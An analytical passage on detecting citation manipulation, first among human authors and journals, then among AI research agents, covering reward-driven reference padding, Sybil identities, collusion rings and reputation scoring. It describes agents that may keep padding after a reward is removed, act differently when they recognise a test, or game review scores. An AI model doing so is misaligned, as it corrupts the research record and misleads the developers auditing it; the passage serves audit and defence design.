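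*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis, 2026) compared 9,431 authors who published mainly in low-impact journals with 9,431 of similar productivity who published mainly in high-impact ones. It combined 13 features of each author's citations, such as how often they cite co-authors. It picked out unusual authors with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and looks for points that end up alone after few splits. To be flagged, an author also had to score far above the high-impact group on a measure of how closely a circle of authors cite each other.

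The procedure flagged 277 authors, 93.5% of whom published mainly in low-impact journals. Nobody knows what share of authors manipulated citations, and the 93.5% figure doesn't measure it. The figure is high partly because the researchers gave the most weight to features that separated the low-impact group from the other group. The ten highest-scoring authors in the low-impact group had between 4 and 14 papers each, so a few mutual citations could make their rates extreme. Spanakis and colleagues state that these patterns do not prove misconduct.

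### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate test can flag mostly honest authors if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 authors manipulate citations, and a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would flag 80 manipulators and 495 honest authors.

| | Authors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating | 100 | 80 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

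About 14% of the flags (80 of 575) are correct. If the auditor acted on every flag, it would penalize about six honest authors for each manipulator caught.

If the test wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest authors instead of 5%, about 62% of its flags would be right. Adding a second test with the original error rates would raise the figure from 14% to 72% among authors flagged by both, if the two tests' errors were independent. The errors of the c²-index and the Gini index would not be independent, because both measure how concentrated the citations are, and a popular textbook author could score highly on both. A reviewer's report demanding citations would be much better as a second piece of evidence.

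Starting from a suspicious group also helps. If 20% of the authors examined had manipulated citations, 80% of the original test's flags would be right. Erdoğan and colleagues started with accounts they suspected of selling citations.

These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has a reliable list of manipulators for measuring the error rates of author-level tests. For this reason, Wren and Georgescu call their method a way to set priorities.

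### From a flag to a finding

An auditor should check the data for errors before investigating a person, because removing errors takes little effort compared with the harm of a wrongful accusation. Wren and Georgescu estimated that for 1.4% of the authors they studied, the person who seemed to cite the author most was the same author under a different spelling.

The next step is to read the citing papers and find out who could have influenced them. The author with the highest Gini index had received 17 or more references from each of 73 papers, 72 of them in one journal. This suggested an editor was involved but did not establish who had added the references.

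The evidence was better for the author with the second-highest value. Wren and Georgescu searched for phrases that preceded the blocks of references to his work and found the same wording in hundreds of papers. They also found a published review that asked for 147 citations, most of them to him. They contacted the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, where he was an editor. The statistics had helped to identify him, but the finding that he had coerced authors into citing his papers came from an investigation by the journal's editors-in-chief.

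Two other authors near the top of the ranking cited each other extensively. They shared a surname and an institution, studied the same subject and often wrote papers together. They benefited from the citations, but close colleagues would also have honest reasons to cite each other. Without evidence that the references were unnecessary or that the two had agreed to trade them, an auditor should leave the case unresolved.

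Intent is particularly hard to establish. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, which gives IOP Publishing's view, says investigators need to judge whether a reference supports the claim and whether the pattern suggests carelessness or deliberate manipulation. It adds that "every questioned author pleads a “carelessness” defence". That defence is more believable when the mistakes credit many unrelated people than when they repeatedly credit one person. An auditor may only need to show that the references do not belong there to correct a score, but punishing someone also requires evidence of what that person did.

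### The dispute over three history of economics journals

Clarivate's suppression of three history of economics journals in 2018 shows what can happen when people read a correction as a punishment. The survey that triggered it, in *History of Economic Ideas*, had 212 references, and it covered only papers from 2015 and 2016, the JIF window for 2017. Edwards and Meardon (2020), in *Observing through 2-Year Impact Windows*, recalculated the JIFs without it:

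| Journal | Citations in JIF numerator | From the survey | JIF with survey | JIF without | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the History of Economic Thought* | 66 | 42 | 1.347 | 0.490 | Yes |
| *European Journal of the History of Economic Thought* | 86 | 44 | 1.147 | 0.560 | Yes |
| *History of Political Economy* | 92 | 48 | 1.415 | 0.677 | No |
| *History of Economic Ideas* | 13 | 1 | 0.289 | 0.267 | Yes, as donor |

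In *Tipping the Scales* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018), Phil Davis looked for evidence of coordination or benefit and found no conflicts of interest. The three suppressed journals had different publishers, the survey's authors were not editors of the recipient journals, and the donor journal had cited itself only once. The survey's restriction to two years was odd, but a regular survey has an obvious reason to cover recent papers.

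The editors and their supporters argued that Clarivate's method penalised small fields. Davis described a large cardiology journal whose editors published a review in 2014 with 261 references to the journal's own papers in the JIF window, more than five times as many citations as the economics survey gave any one journal. These references made up less than 2% of the 14,539 citations in the JIF's numerator, so they hardly affected the JIF, and Clarivate did not suppress the journal.

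In Retraction Watch's *Journals punished by high-profile indexing service cry foul, demand a recount* (2018), Clarivate defended its decision by arguing that the survey had distorted the JIFs too much for it to publish meaningful figures. It said, "We do not infer impure motives". It also said it had no mechanism for removing one article's citations, and that doing so would be disingenuous because the article was part of the published record.

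Clarivate had good reason to withhold the inflated JIFs, but its refusal to recalculate them is harder to defend. Edwards and Meardon recalculated them with simple subtraction, and Clarivate could have published both figures with an explanation. Clarivate also let *History of Political Economy* keep a JIF that the same survey had doubled, and did not explain why it treated this journal differently. Edwards and Meardon suggest that a smaller share of the donor's citations to the journal may have fallen in the JIF window.

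Giocoli, the donor journal's editor, offered to label future surveys so that Clarivate could exclude them, and says that Clarivate refused. According to a message quoted in *JHET's Editors' One-Year Report* (Duarte and Hurtado, 2019), a Clarivate manager later accepted that this was not a "traditional" case of stacking, because the citations were not reciprocal and the field was small. Clarivate still never restored the three journals' JIFs for 2017, though all three received JIFs again the following year.

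### Sanctions and their effects

Self-citation can stay down for years after a journal is suppressed, as Davis reported in The Scholarly Kitchen in 2017, but suppression does not always work. When the library journal *Interlending & Document Supply* returned in 2015, 96% of its self-citations fell within the JIF window, up from 73% in 2014. Most of the self-citations came from surveys by its editor.

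One sanction for individual scientists is exclusion from Clarivate's list of Highly Cited Researchers. Clarivate uses an algorithm to draw up a longlist, then screens the candidates qualitatively. It excluded about 300 people in 2021, or 4.5% of the candidates. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* reports 500 exclusions for 2022, 1,000 for 2023, more than 2,000 for 2024 and 2,400 for 2025. Reasons for exclusion include unusual self-citation, unusual citation within a group, retractions over integrity issues and extremely high output.

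Clarivate has also applied its criteria more widely, so the increase doesn't show that manipulation is growing. It also doesn't show that exclusion deters anyone. To test that, researchers would have to track the citation patterns of excluded scientists and compare any changes with those among similar scientists who stayed on the list.

Correcting the record can be simpler than punishing someone. Besançon and colleagues report that in an earlier case of sneaked references, the publisher removed them after Crossref asked. Wren and Georgescu suggest limiting how many citations from one paper can count towards an author's score. With a limit of three, a paper with 45 references to one author would add only three citations to that author's score, and nobody would have to prove why the other 42 were there. Some honest authors would lose credit under this rule, and a seller could get around it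 by spreading the references over 15 papers.

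## Auditing citation credit in an automated research pipeline

To detect manipulated citations, an auditor needs a record of who cited whom and a baseline of normal citing. A research pipeline can keep a far more complete record than a journal, but it may have no baseline to compare that record with. Some detection methods therefore work better on research agents than on people, and others work worse.

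| Method | With research agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare references with the text and metadata | Better | Software can check every reference before the score counts |
| Compare citations with readership | Better | Logs show which papers the agent opened |
| Look for citation demands in reviews | Better | Logs keep every review and draft, though padding in advance still leaves no demand |
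| Self-citation share | Unclear | Copies of an agent may or may not count as one author |
| Largest donor's share, Gini index | Worse | One owner can spread citations over many identities |
| Comparison with matched authors | Worse | New agents have no career history |
| Null model of expected citations | Worse, unless the developer can rerun the agents | Agents that share a model may favour the same papers innocently |

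### Checking every reference

People who audit journals usually see only the finished papers, but a developer can record every search an agent runs, the results it gets, the files it opens, and each draft and review. These records show what else the agent could have cited, which bibliometricians have to guess for human authors. If an agent's searches returned 500 papers and another agent wrote 20 of them, choosing citations at random from those results would give the other agent about 4% of the citations, however many papers it has published.

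Separate software should write the log, so the agent can't edit it. The same software can check that each reference exists, that its identifier leads to the right paper, that the main text mentions it, and that the agent opened it. These checks would catch invented references, sneaked references and reference lists that the text never uses.

The automatic checks would not catch a real paper that the agent opened and mentioned but did not need. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built an agent that tries to improve on a published method and writes a paper about the result. They report problems with proper citation and with fabricated descriptions that were hard to detect. An agent could also open a file just to leave a trace in the log, so the checks are better at catching careless citation than deliberate manipulation.

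A stricter publishing format might help. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a shared record for communities of AI agents in which nobody can alter a published item and every item names its publisher. Agents must declare which parts of their work count as evidence, and a citation can point to something as small as a single table cell. Software can then reject a citation that leads nowhere or relies on undeclared evidence. It can't tell whether an argument is sound, and Pratt deliberately leaves that judgement and any reputation scoring to each community. The published examples are synthetic, so nobody knows yet whether such precise citations reduce padding. Precise citations would at least make a needless reference easier to spot, because the reader could see what it was supposed to support.

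### Spreading citations over many identities

Several author-level methods look for concentration, such as one paper with 45 references to the same person. An owner of research agents can avoid detection by registering 45 identities that each write one paper citing the favoured agent once. The Gini index of citations per citing paper is then 0, and each identity supplies only about 2% of the citations.

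This is much easier for an agent's owner than for a scientist, because creating the extra identities and papers takes so little work. In a closed pipeline, the developer can avoid the problem by issuing the identities and recording who controls each one. On an open platform, an auditor has to group identities by owner, payment account or underlying model before calculating any of these measures, and a careful owner will try to hide the connections.

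Poor topical fit also becomes a weaker clue to manipulation, because a language model can usually write a plausible sentence connecting a reference to the paper's subject.

### Models that prefer the same papers

Agents may also favour the same papers without any scheme, because language models tend to cite work that is already famous. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models strongly favoured highly cited and recent papers, short titles and prestigious venues. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the real papers among them had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because human reference lists also contain more famous papers than a random sample would. A fairer baseline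 would be the references in human papers.

Models agree on which papers to cite even when they can't see which ones are famous. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 120 real papers about one machine-learning technique. Each model wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, it saw 30 papers chosen at random and could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

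The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of the citations, 1.5 to 1.9 times the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers were never cited, although each appeared about 30 times. The models also tended to favour the same papers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies.

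Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their pooled choices looked almost random. One expert did 41 of the 53, so this is a small sample of human taste, though excluding that expert did not change the result. The important finding for an auditor is that the models share a preference that the experts did not show. This doesn't mean the models chose badly, since near-random choices are a poor standard for which papers deserved citation.

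The preference comes mostly from the content of the papers. GPT-5 mini still favoured the same papers after other models reworded the titles and abstracts, and when the researchers moved the text to a different record, its preference followed the text. The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work. Mixing models helps only partly, as the best combination of the eleven still had about 55% of the average model's excess overlap between reference lists. So an auditor can't assume that two agents from different companies would cite independently.

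The preference also depends on how many references the agents are allowed to cite. In pilot runs without the ten-reference limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from random ones. Shared preferences are likely to matter more in pipelines with short reference lists.

Alemohammad and colleagues also let eight of the models repeat the task for twelve rounds, adding 120 model-written papers to the pool after each round. Random choice would have given the most-cited tenth of papers 15.6% of the citations at the start and 29.1% by the last round. The pool had grown twelvefold while the number of citations per round stayed about the same, so most papers had few citations and small differences due to chance counted for more. A 25% cut-off would have flagged most of the models in the first round, but by the last it would also have flagged a random chooser.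 An auditor of a growing pipeline should therefore recalculate the random-choice baseline regularly.

### An example with 40 agents

Suppose a developer runs 40 agents and rewards each one for citations from the others. Agent A makes 400 citations, and agent B wrote 2% of the papers that A could have cited. If A chose at random, we would expect 0.02 × 400 = 8 citations to B, but A cites B 22 times. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8, the chance of 22 or more is about 1 in 30,000.

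The auditor didn't pick this pair in advance, though. There are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs of agents, and some will look odd by chance. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that CIDRE uses, and a false discovery rate of 1%, the limit for the *m*-th smallest p-value is

0.01 × *m* ÷ 1,560.

The limit is 0.0000321 for *m* = 5 and 0.0000385 for *m* = 6. This pair's p-value of 0.0000334 falls between them, so the pair passes only if at least six pairs, including this one, have p-values about that low.

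Suppose that all 40 agents run on one model, and that B writes the kind of paper the model tends to cite. If this doubles the expected number of citations from 8 to 16, the chance of 22 or more rises to about 0.09, which is too high to justify flagging the pair. Doubling is slightly more than the effect Alemohammad and colleagues measured for the most-cited tenth of papers, but it is plausible for an agent whose papers are nearly all of this kind.

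Correcting for multiple tests does not protect against this mistake and can make it worse. If the model's bias toward B's papers doubles B's citations from every agent, each of the other 39 agents has a 9% chance of citing B at least 22 times, assuming that each also makes 400 citations. We would expect three or four to do so. If the model is equally biased toward a second agent's papers, there will be about seven such pairs, enough for all of these false alarms to pass the correction and look like a ring of colluding agents.

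A tiny p-value is evidence against the null model, but the null model can be wrong for reasons other than collusion. Here the auditor assumed that A would choose among papers at random. A better null model would use B's share of the citations that other agents give, instead of B's share of the papers. If the others give B 4% of their citations, A would be expected to cite B 16 times, and this number accounts for the taste A shares with the other agents.

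But the better null model can hide real manipulation. If most agents pad their references in B's favour, B's share of citations rises and the auditor comes to expect the padding. Journal auditors face the same problem, but they can often look back to the years before a scheme began. The agents in a pipeline may have trained under a citation reward from the start, in which case there is no record of how they would cite without it.

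### Rerunning the agents without the incentive

A developer can record how agents cite without a citation reward by removing the reward and giving the same agents the same tasks, search results and candidate papers. Medical publishing has no comparable record because nobody can repeat ten years of it without impact factors.

The audit should compare the agent with a version of the model from before the citation training, or with a copy trained the same way but without the citation reward. Changing the scoring rule for one run is not enough, because an agent that learned to pad its references during training may keep doing it when padding no longer raises its score. Retraining a large model for an audit would be expensive, so a developer might test a smaller one first. The agents should also be unable to tell which version of the experiment they are in, since an agent that recognises a test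 might behave differently.

In the 40-agent example, suppose A cites B 22 times on average with the reward and 16 times without it. The reward then accounts for about six citations, and the shared taste explains the rest of the excess. If the average stays at 22 without the reward, the reward is not the cause, and the auditor should look at the content of B's papers or at the search tool. If the average falls to 8, the reward explains the whole excess.

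One pair of runs would not be enough to distinguish these cases. The counts of 22 and 16 differ by 6, but if both follow a Poisson distribution, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(22 + 16), or about 6.2. With ten runs of each kind, the totals would differ by about 60 with a standard deviation of 19.5, which is hard to attribute to chance. Repeated runs also let the auditor measure how much the counts vary instead of assuming a Poisson distribution. The auditor should run the rewarded version again as well, because the original 22 was noticed for being unusually high and may partly be luck.

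Hiding the authors' names tests a different explanation. If A cites B less when it can't see who wrote each paper, A was responding to B's identity. Invented replacement names can also affect A's choices, so the auditor should shuffle them several times. Alemohammad and colleagues found that invented surnames and shuffled years together explained about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences between papers, and that the surnames were responsible for most of this. Putting B's name on other agents' papers is more informative still, because it shows whether A's citations follow the name or the text. Even this test could miss a partner that A recognises by its style or by a hidden phrase.

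Ji, Lei and colleagues (2025) ran simpler experiments of this kind in *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research*, simulating a community of authors with three models that are now old. Normally, the simulated search engine offered each author the 20 most-cited papers relevant to the topic. When it offered 20 relevant papers at random instead, the most-cited papers became less dominant with every model. Masking all citation information had a smaller effect, and with GPT-3.5 it made no substantial difference. The researchers weren't testing a citation reward, but the result suggests checking the search tool before blaming an agent. If A's search tool ranks papers by citations, B's early lead will bring it more citations whatever A is rewarded for.

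A rerun can show that the reward caused extra citations, but not that the citations were undeserved. The reward might have led A to search more thoroughly and find relevant work, so somebody still has to read a sample of the added references. The rerun also doesn't show that A and B coordinated, though the developer may not need to know. Intent matters when an editor is accused of stacking because the editor's reputation is at stake, but a developer can change a reward that produces needless references without establishing intent.

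### Why fake identities defeat symmetric scores

A developer can also choose a score that is harder to inflate. The main obstacle on an open platform is Sybil identities, which one party controls and uses to vouch for each other. A reputation function turns a network of links, such as citations, into a score for each member. Traupman explains that the function is symmetric if relabelling the members leaves their scores unchanged, so that only a member's position in the network matters. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities.

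A small example shows why. Agents P, R and M each cite Q, and Q cites P. Q has three citations and the highest score, and M has none. M then registers four identities, P\*, Q\*, R\* and M\*, and gives them the same links as the originals:

- Original network: P → Q, R → Q, M → Q, Q → P
- M's copy: P\* → Q\*, R\* → Q\*, M\* → Q\*, Q\* → P\*

The network now has two identical halves. Swapping the names of the halves would change nothing, so a symmetric function must give Q\* the same score as Q. M controls Q\*, so it owns an identity that scores as high as the best agent on the platform. Creating the copy took four accounts and four citations. The only symmetric functions that avoid this problem are useless because they give everybody the same score.

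Citation counts, the h-index and the standard version of PageRank (Google's method for ranking web pages by their links) are all symmetric. *MeritRank* (2022) notes that PageRank too fails to withstand Sybil attacks. The agent h-index that Dogah proposed has the same weakness unless the platform can reliably tell which accounts share an owner. The theorem doesn't apply to scores that use other information, such as verified identities or the results of experiments.

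### Measuring trust from chosen starting points

An asymmetric function can treat some members differently from the start. Suppose the auditor trusts P and scores only agents reachable from P by following citations. P cites Q, so Q gets a score. Nobody in the original network cites anyone in M's copy, so Q\* gets no score.

If an honest agent does cite a fake one, the system can limit how much trust the fake one gains by giving each link a capacity, the largest amount of trust that can pass through it. In an example from *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to an attacker, who creates four more identities and joins them with links of up to 1,000 units. All the trust that reaches these identities still has to pass through the first two links, so the total can't exceed 20, even if the attacker adds thousands more.

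AgentValve applies the idea to payments between AI agents. A payment goes through only if enough trust is available along the paths from the payer to the recipient. Zhang and colleagues prove that the amount honest agents risk losing to dishonest sellers stays within the limit set by such links. In tests of a prototype, the limit held with up to 10,000 simulated fake identities. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

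These limits hold only if the starting points are honest, and somebody has to choose them. *MeritRank* describes attacks on three types of reputation score that earlier work had reported as Sybil tolerant, and aims only to limit the damage. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than those of Cheng and Friedman.

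The scoring also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In the small example, R gets no score because nobody cites R, and a brilliant newcomer whom P and its contacts had never noticed would get none either. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how this works with real payments. It rates a seller for a particular buyer by looking at what other customers of the buyer's existing suppliers also buy. A seller with no such connection gets no rating.

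In return, the ratings are harder to manipulate. Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks on 813 buyers and found that pushing a fake seller up a buyer's rankings cost about 20% of the buyer's total spending under their method, compared with 0.9% under the usual method, which counts how many similar customers a seller has. For 23.6% of buyers, the seller their method ranked first was the next new seller the buyer used, compared with 3.7% for a simple ranking by number of customers.

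In a market where trust extends to similar customers, an attacker has to spend real money at an honest seller to look like one. That protection would not carry over fully to citations, because an agent can cite a trusted paper for free. A rule that trusts agents for citing the right papers would therefore be easy to exploit. A citation-based trust system should pass trust only from a trusted agent to the work it cites.

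Shared preferences create a further problem. The limit of 20 units held because only two honest agents trusted the attacker. If 38 honest agents run on the same model, all of them might cite a paper written to suit that model. At 10 units each, the attacker would receive up to 380 units of trust without any fake identities. This inference combines two lines of research that nobody has tested together, but it suggests choosing starting points that don't all depend on one model. Human experts would be the safest choice, though they have little time.

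### Manipulation of on-chain reputation

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides field evidence of what happens when AI agents can rate each other almost for free. It studies ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The researchers collected records covering more than 170,000 agents from three blockchains between January and May 2026.

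The standard doesn't allow owners to rate their own agents, much as Dogah's proposal discounts citations between agents with the same owner. An owner can get around the rule by funding a new account and leaving the rating from there. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced where each reviewer's first money came from and flagged groups that shared a source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
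| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score across a threshold of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Manipulating a score costs so little partly because most agents have so few ratings that one new rating of 100 typically lifts the score past 90. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

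Accounts funded from the same source may not have the same owner, since a company might set up accounts for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups of reviewers moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like a program than independent opinions and gives some support for common ownership. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some owners may have been attacking competitors, or some of the flagged reviewers may have been honest and strict.

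These percentages are poor forecasts for a research platform. At most 15% of the registered agents on any of the three blockchains had a valid registration and a working service, so many of the ratings concern agents that do nothing. But the study shows that people will create large numbers of fake reviewers when each costs less than a cent, and that a ban on rating one's own agent does little to stop them.

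Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per owner instead of per account, using the median instead of the mean, and requiring evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. A research pipeline could adopt the last idea by counting a citation only when the log shows that the citing agent used the cited result. An agent might then use other agents' code or data unnecessarily, but that would at least take more work than adding a reference.

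### Scoring by the weakest signal

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, November 2026) proposes scoring authors by the minimum of several signals, to make it pointless to inflate just one. An agent that scores 6 for citations, 5 for replication and 4 for reviews would get an overall score of 4. Buying citations until that signal reaches 9 would raise the agent's average from 5 to 6 but leave its minimum at 4.

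Gaming can still raise the minimum when the easily inflated signal is also the lowest. If the scores are 4 for citations and 6 for each of the others, padding citations can raise the minimum from 4 to 6, but no further. Prost proves a general version of this for a model in which each gaming action changes the signals in fixed proportions. Either some mixture of actions raises every signal by more than the effort it takes, or the gain from gaming is limited by how uneven the attacker's signals initially were. The choice of signals is therefore crucial. Taking the minimum would not help if writing in a certain style raised citations, reviews and replication scores together.

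The proof covers a simplified model, and the rest of the evidence comes from simulations on synthetic data. In these simulations, networks of fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers lost rank once they went beyond a small scale, but the link between rank and quality among honest authors also weakened. For example, if an author's work is excellent but unfashionable, taking the minimum would reduce a perfect replication record to the level of a poor citation count.

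Prost specified a full publishing system, called MagMell, but did not build it. Reviewers can stake some of their reputation on an assessment, and they lose that stake if the assessment proves wrong. In the simulations, criticism was rarely settled because the necessary evidence was seldom available. This matters for any system that relies on members to expose bad work, since they have little reason to take the risk if nobody rules on their complaints. No one has tested the design against real authors or agents with something to gain.

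### Checks the agents cannot control

All these designs are meant to make opinions harder to fake. A developer can also score work by checks that don't depend on opinions, such as an independent replication, a hidden test set or a proof that a computer can verify. Adding identities or trading citations doesn't make a false result replicate. Zhong and colleagues found no gaming in their main study after they took the scoring away from the agents and made several other repairs.

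The checks have to be independent, though. If the replicating agent runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the paper, both may make the same mistake. An automated reviewer's score is also still an opinion. The agent built by Miyai and colleagues scored 5.75 with an AI reviewer, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers from earlier systems, but the researchers found important limitations when they examined its papers themselves. They list gaming of review scores as a risk.

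Independent checks also take longer than agents take to produce results. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, told groups of coding agents to make useful progress in an assigned field. Within weeks the agents had produced work that the researchers estimated would take them months to review fully. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked so far, and a computer had verified some of the proofs.

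A developer who can't check every paper can check a random sample and penalize failures heavily. If the developer checks one paper in ten, a penalty of more than 50 points outweighs, on average, a gain of 5 points from a bad paper. The penalty has to fall on an account's owner or on the model in training, because an attacker can abandon the account.

Another limit of replication is that it shows whether a result holds but not whether it is useful to anyone. An agent rewarded only for replicable results could do well by publishing safe, trivial ones. Citations from agents that went on to use a result are some evidence that it was useful, and collecting them takes almost no effort.

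Citations are worth keeping as one signal, provided that they don't feed directly into the reward. They can help decide which papers to check first, since an error does the most damage in a result that many others have built on. Using them this way also changes the incentive to pad citations, because an agent that inflates a bad paper's count makes it more likely that somebody will check the paper and find the problem.
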